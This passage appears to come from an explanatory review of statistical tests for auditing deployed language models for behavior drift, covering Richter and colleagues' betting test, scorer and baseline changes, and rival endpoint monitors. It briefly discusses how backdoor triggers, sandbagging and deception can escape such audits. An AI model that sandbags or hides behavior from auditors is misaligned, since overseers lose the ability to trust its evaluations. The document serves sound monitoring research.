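| | Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B | Llama 3 70B and Aya-23-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean BLEU, Llama with simple prompts | 0.168 | 0.079 |
| Mean BLEU, Llama with few-shot prompts | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Mean BLEU, Aya | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| Tolerance ε | about 0.0072 | 0.0604 |
| Runs | 32 | 10 |
| Result | alarm in nearly all runs after about 100 samples | no alarm in up to 600 samples |

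The smaller pair gave the fastest detection in the paper, but it was also an easy case. Aya's advantage in mean BLEU was about 16 times the gain from few-shot prompts, and the two models came from different developers, so the change was more like replacing a model than updating it.

A shift was much harder to detect in the larger pair. Few-shot prompts raised Llama's score by 0.041, while Aya's advantage was 0.044, so the shift was about as large as the change the developer had agreed to accept. A tolerance of 0.0604 also reduces the auditor's wealth by about 6% on every prompt. The lack of an alarm is therefore expected and is little evidence of the test's power on large models.

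With simple prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored less than half as high as the 8-billion one, though on a smaller set of prompts. The larger model is unlikely to be the worse translator. Richter and colleagues noticed that Llama models sometimes misread the instructions or added unnecessary English text, which lowers BLEU. The test may therefore have responded to these errors as well as to translation quality.

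### What "hundreds of prompts" covers

Richter and colleagues say that their test detects changes in behavior with hundreds of prompts. Their evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two behaviors, and batches of up to 100. The shifts came from deliberate training on unsafe answers, thousands of steps of unrelated fine-tuning, or swapping one model for another. All the models date from 2024 or shortly before, and current models are far more capable. Many now reason before answering, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning can hide drift that is otherwise measurable.

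Auditing several behaviors would take more prompts. The exact test can feed all the scores into one network, but it can't set a separate tolerance for each behavior. Richter and colleagues suggest running one test per behavior with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the wealth needed for an alarm by the number of tests. For ten behaviors at α = 0.05, the threshold rises from 20 to 200, which takes about 77% more prompts at the same growth rate. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) shows that averaging or multiplying the wealth from several tests can be faster when many of them detect a shift. Multiplying would be risky here because it generally requires independent data, and the behavior scores would come from the same answers.

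There appears to be no independent replication of the experiments so far, nor a direct comparison with a rival test on the same models. Later papers address neighboring problems:

- *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a different betting test to catch services that secretly mix in another model's answers. At a mixing level of 30%, it stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family, and after about 68 for an unrelated model. It detected a small temperature change in only about 1% of runs. With 2,000 runs per setting, its measured false alarm rate of 0.45% is also much more precise than a rate based on 24.
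- Chauvin (2026), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detects as little as one step of fine-tuning by requesting a single token at a time. The method needs the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, which some providers don't reveal, and it looks for any change in the model and not for a change in a particular behavior.
- Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, monitor one stream of data against a stored reference set, so they don't need a second model running alongside. In their experiments, as few as 30 reference examples were enough to control false alarms. Their guarantee is weaker, however: it concerns the average time until a false alarm, and it holds only approximately for a finite reference set.

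An auditor can't tell from these results how many prompts a toxicity audit of a current model would take. They could find out by fine-tuning copies of the model to produce shifts of several known sizes and running the test on each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes this approach with a different method. It induces drift at known doses, calculates how many more questions a finer measurement would need, and, when it finds no drift, reports how large an undetected drift could be.

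## What an alarm or a silence means in a deployment audit

An alarm is evidence that the two models' behavior scores differ by more than the tolerance, but not that the model has become worse. The network bets on any difference it detects, so a model that has become less toxic can also set off an alarm. The auditor has to look at the scores to see which way they moved. Silence is weaker evidence that behavior hasn't changed, because a change may be within the tolerance or the auditor may have stopped too soon.

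The interpretations of an alarm and of a silence both assume that the scorer stays the same, the baseline model's answers are still available, the prompts resemble real use, and the score captures the behavior being audited. Any of these assumptions can fail after deployment.

### When the scorer changes

Perspective API is a hosted service, so Jigsaw can change it while an audit is running. An auditor who uses another language model as a judge has the same problem, because the judge's provider can update it.

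The harm from updating the scorer depends on when the auditor scores the baseline's answers. In the procedure of Richter and colleagues, the same scorer rates both models' answers to each prompt at the same time. If the audited model is an exact copy of the baseline, any scorer will give the two models the same distribution of scores, so an update can't raise the false alarm rate above α. If the models differ slightly, a new scorer may enlarge a difference that was within the tolerance or shrink one that was above it. The danger is greater when an auditor compares today's scores with baseline scores saved a year ago, because a change in the scorer then looks like a change in the model. Auditors should therefore save the baseline's answers, not only their scores, and score them again with the current scorer.

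Some companies have no baseline to re-score, and instead have an AI judge rate their product's answers and watch whether the average falls. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a fixed set of human-rated items to such a monitor. The current judge re-scores one of these items at regular intervals, and a second betting test tracks the gap between its ratings and the human ones. Since the items never change, only a change in the judge can move the gap.

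Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items, replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash after item 300. With 200 human-rated items and one re-scoring for every five positions in the stream, the second test detected the replacement in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and one re-scoring for every twenty positions, it detected the replacement in only 7% of runs. The monitor never misattributed the change of judge to the product, but Li points out that this was partly guaranteed, since the monitor tested only for falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones.

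A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case because it made a healthy product look worse. Li's rule attributes the alarm to the judge if the second test raises an alarm before the main one or within a set number of items after it. With a limit of 300 items, it did so in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. The product had also got worse in half of these runs. Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict in those cases, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable.

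Li also tried a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeated after every observation, which the paper describes as the industry's usual practice. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams of assistant answers and 67% of the unchanged streams of summaries, compared with 3% for the betting test. This shows how repeated testing increases false alarms much more clearly than Richter and colleagues' comparison with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does.

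A toxicity auditor could re-score a few hundred fixed texts in the same way. If the scorer always gives the same text the same score, the auditor doesn't need a statistical test, because one changed score reveals an update. Running a classifier with fixed weights on the auditor's own computer would avoid the problem.

### When the baseline is no longer available

The test sends every prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, so someone has to keep the baseline running. A developer can do this for its own models, but a regulator who reaches models through an API depends on the provider to do it.

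Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access path the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. It still favored founders from elite universities, though about four fifths as much as before. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and missed their own notice periods in both cases Facchini could check. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

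The best substitute for a live baseline model is a large stock of its answers, collected while it is still available. The false alarm bound still holds if the auditor uses each stored answer only once, because the network then places each bet before training on that answer. But an audit of 2,000 prompts a year would use up 24,000 stored answers in twelve years.

Reusing the answers breaks the bound. Any finite sample differs a little from the distribution it came from, and a network that sees the same sample repeatedly can learn to bet on this accidental difference even if the model hasn't changed. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe a remedy for tests that compare a stream of scores with a fixed reference sample. Every bet pays a charge large enough to cover the sample's likely error. With n stored scores, a simple formula for that error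 is

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where δ limits the chance that the true error is larger. For 2,000 stored scores and δ = 0.05, the error is about 0.03. The auditor then profits only if the average rank of the new scores among the stored ones is more than three percentage points from the middle, so the test can miss smaller shifts however long it runs. The overall false alarm rate can also reach α + (1 − α)δ, which is 9.75% if α and δ are both 5%.

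### Rare behaviors and recognized audits

An audit's result holds only for the population of prompts it draws from. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If the trigger never appears in that population, drawing more prompts from it won't help detect the backdoor.

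Rare behaviors are also hard to detect, even when the prompts sometimes bring them out. Suppose the baseline never gives a toxic answer and the audited model gives one on 1 prompt in 1,000, with scores of 0 or 1 and q = 0.4 as in the earlier examples. The distance is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, well below a tolerance of 0.0038, so the tolerance test counts this as no shift. That tolerance would allow toxic answers on up to 1 prompt in 210. The exact test can detect the change, but each toxic answer multiplies wealth by at most 1.8, so an alarm requires at least six of them. Getting six takes about 6,000 prompts on average, plus however many the network needs to learn the pattern.

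Faults that affect only some requests have a similar effect. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak. If 16% of a service's answers come from a faulty version, the neural net distance is only 16% of what it would be if all of them did. For small shifts, the number of prompts needed to detect the change grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance, so the auditor would need about 40 times as many as if every answer came from the faulty version.

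Testing groups of prompts separately helps if the change is concentrated in one group. Li simulated a mild drop in quality limited to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of the three budgets tried, but a monitor that tested each topic separately did. An auditor could collect extra prompts on the subjects where failures would do the most harm and test them separately, though each test would then need a stricter threshold.

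A provider that recognizes an audit may also give the auditor different answers than it gives customers, so the workshop paper by Richter and colleagues proposes that a regulator pose as an ordinary customer and audit continuously.

### Behaviors that are hard to score

Some of the behaviors that matter most for safety have no good scorer. Richter and colleagues note that a prompt and its answer may not contain enough information to score deception, hallucination or sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model is sandbagging or can't do better. The test could detect that a model's results on a set of hard problems had fallen since its approval, but the auditor couldn't determine the cause from the test alone.

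Auditors could fall back on an imperfect score that correlates with the behavior. Consistent errors, such as rating every text too low, do little harm because the network can learn to compensate. A score that also responds to other properties of the text is more of a problem. If an AI judge tends to mark evasive answers as deceptive, an alarm might only mean that the developer has made the model more cautious. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a model could become more deceptive in ways that the judge doesn't detect.

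Most audits would cover several behaviors. A joint exact test can detect changes in how they occur together. For example, two models may give toxic answers equally often and false answers equally often, while only one tends to give answers that are both. But the prompts must be able to bring out all the behaviors, and an alarm doesn't show which one changed. The auditor can set a single tolerance for the joint distribution, but can't control how much of it each behavior uses. Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction show which behavior changed and let the auditor set a tolerance for each, but they have the disadvantage calculated earlier.

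### Late changes and repeated audits

A deployed model may work normally for a long time before it changes, and the longer it does, the more prompts the tolerance test may need after the change to raise an alarm. Suppose nothing changes for 1,000 prompts and the network bets almost nothing because it has found no difference. With ε = 0.0038, the tolerance alone cuts wealth to exp(−3.8), or about 0.02. If the model then changes, wealth has to grow about 900-fold to reach 20. In the earlier example where the auditor won 57.5% of the bets, wealth grew by 0.0062 per prompt on the log scale after subtracting the tolerance. At that rate, the alarm would come about 1,100 prompts after the change, compared with 480 if the change had been there from the start. After 10,000 unchanged prompts, it would take about 6,600 prompts.

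The real delay would be longer because the network trains on all past pairs. If a change comes after 1,000 prompts, only 9% of the training data reflect it 100 prompts later.

Restarting with a wealth of 1 removes the accumulated loss, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Twelve yearly audits at 5% each have up to a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm. To keep the total at 5%, the auditor could run each audit at 0.42%, which raises the threshold from 20 to 240 and takes about 83% more prompts at the same growth rate. If the number of audits is unknown, the auditor can run audit number k at 5% divided by k(k + 1), since these levels never add up to more than 5%.

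Liu and colleagues avoid separate audits by dividing the initial unit of wealth among many bettors who start at different times. Each bettor holds its share in cash until it starts, so it loses nothing while the model is unchanged. The auditor raises an alarm when the bettors' total wealth reaches 1/α. Because the shares add up to 1, the false alarm rate stays at or below α for the whole period.

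However, the bettor who starts just after the change has only a small share of the wealth. If the change comes after t₀ observations, this reduces log wealth by about ln t₀, plus a smaller term, and Liu and colleagues prove that a delay of order ln t₀ is unavoidable under this kind of false alarm guarantee. After 10,000 unchanged prompts, ln t₀ is 9.2, while the tolerance would have reduced log wealth by 38. After 1,000 prompts, ln t₀ is 6.9 and the tolerance's reduction is only 3.8, so dividing the wealth this way isn't worthwhile in a short audit. Starting a new bettor after each batch instead of each prompt would make the loss from dividing the wealth smaller.

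Liu and colleagues' method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods on artificial data and corrupted images when the shift followed 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged observations. Nobody knows yet how well it would work with the audit test, where each bettor would need its own network. A simpler step is to use the repaired bet described earlier, which makes no deduction for the tolerance when the auditor sets the stake λ to 0.

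### Tests for any change in output

Several other methods look for any change in a service's output, not for a change in a chosen behavior. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the wording of answers from commercial services with answers from the Llama weights Meta released. In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one model, and 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test by Zhu and colleagues ranks each answer from a service among many answers from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely.

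Chauvin ran the log-probability method described earlier every hour at 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes, but neither would give details. The method is less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the model less. Only 23% of the OpenRouter marketplace endpoints that responded return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues later removed the need for log probabilities by using prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely output, so that even a small change in the model can change which token it produces.

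Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed Stability Monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. It is the closest method to the audit test because it also uses e-values to add up evidence over time. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests and compares the first tokens of the replies with a stored baseline. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version or reduced numerical precision at the next check. Detecting a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests. All the checks share one baseline sample and therefore its sampling error, and the paper doesn't explain how the combined evidence accounts for that error.

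| Test | Access needed | What it compares | Sequential? | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit test (Richter and colleagues) | Answers from both models, and a scorer | Distributions of behavior scores | Yes | The chosen behavior has shifted |
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | Answers from the service, and from released weights or an earlier date | Wording of answers | No | Output differs from the reference |
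| Rank-based uniformity test (Zhu and colleagues) | One answer per prompt, and a local copy of the model | Rank of each answer among the local model's answers | No | The service doesn't match the local copy |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin) | Log probabilities of one token | Average log probabilities at two times | No | The model or its infrastructure has changed |
| Stability Monitor (Leshin and colleagues) | 800 short replies per check | First tokens of replies | Yes | Output has changed since the baseline, for any reason |

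Most of these tests need no behavior scorer and can run often with few resources, but an auditor can't tell from their alarms whether the change matters. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a service run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

Even a large difference in performance doesn't identify its cause. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unofficial resellers of well-known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API but about 37% through the three resellers they examined. They caution that such a gap doesn't reveal which model is answering, and that a service that passes a check may not stay consistent afterwards.

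### Using the test as a screen

The test's value as a screen before a full evaluation is still uncertain, because Richter and colleagues tried it only on open models and report no audit of a commercial service.

A developer is better placed to use the test than a regulator, since it can keep the old model, may have real prompts from users, and decides when the model changes. Before each release, the developer could run one test per behavior, with a tolerance based on a change it considers harmless. After an alarm, it would delay the release until it had fully evaluated that behavior. The baseline should remain the model that passed the last full evaluation, not the previous release, because small changes can add up. Ten updates that each move the distribution by 0.0038 could move it by 0.038 in total, even though no single update exceeds the tolerance.

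When a regulator certifies the model, it should collect a large stock of answers, record the settings that produced them, keep the prompts private and, if it has the power, require the provider to keep the certified version available. Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version and that changes to the model, not fixed dates, trigger new audits.

Because providers don't always announce changes, a regulator could run one of the cheaper tests continuously and start the behavior test on new prompts whenever the cheaper test raises an alarm. Chauvin suggests this role for log-probability tracking. The regulator should still run the behavior test occasionally without an alarm, since the cheaper test could miss a change that affects only certain prompts.

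An alarm should lead to a full evaluation before any penalty. Suppose a regulator audits 100 models, of which 10 have really shifted, and the test detects 80% of real shifts. It would produce about eight correct alarms and, at α = 0.05, up to four or five false ones, so more than a third of the alarms could be wrong. Continuing each test until wealth reaches 400 would lower the limit on the false alarm probability to 0.25% per model, but would take about twice as many prompts.
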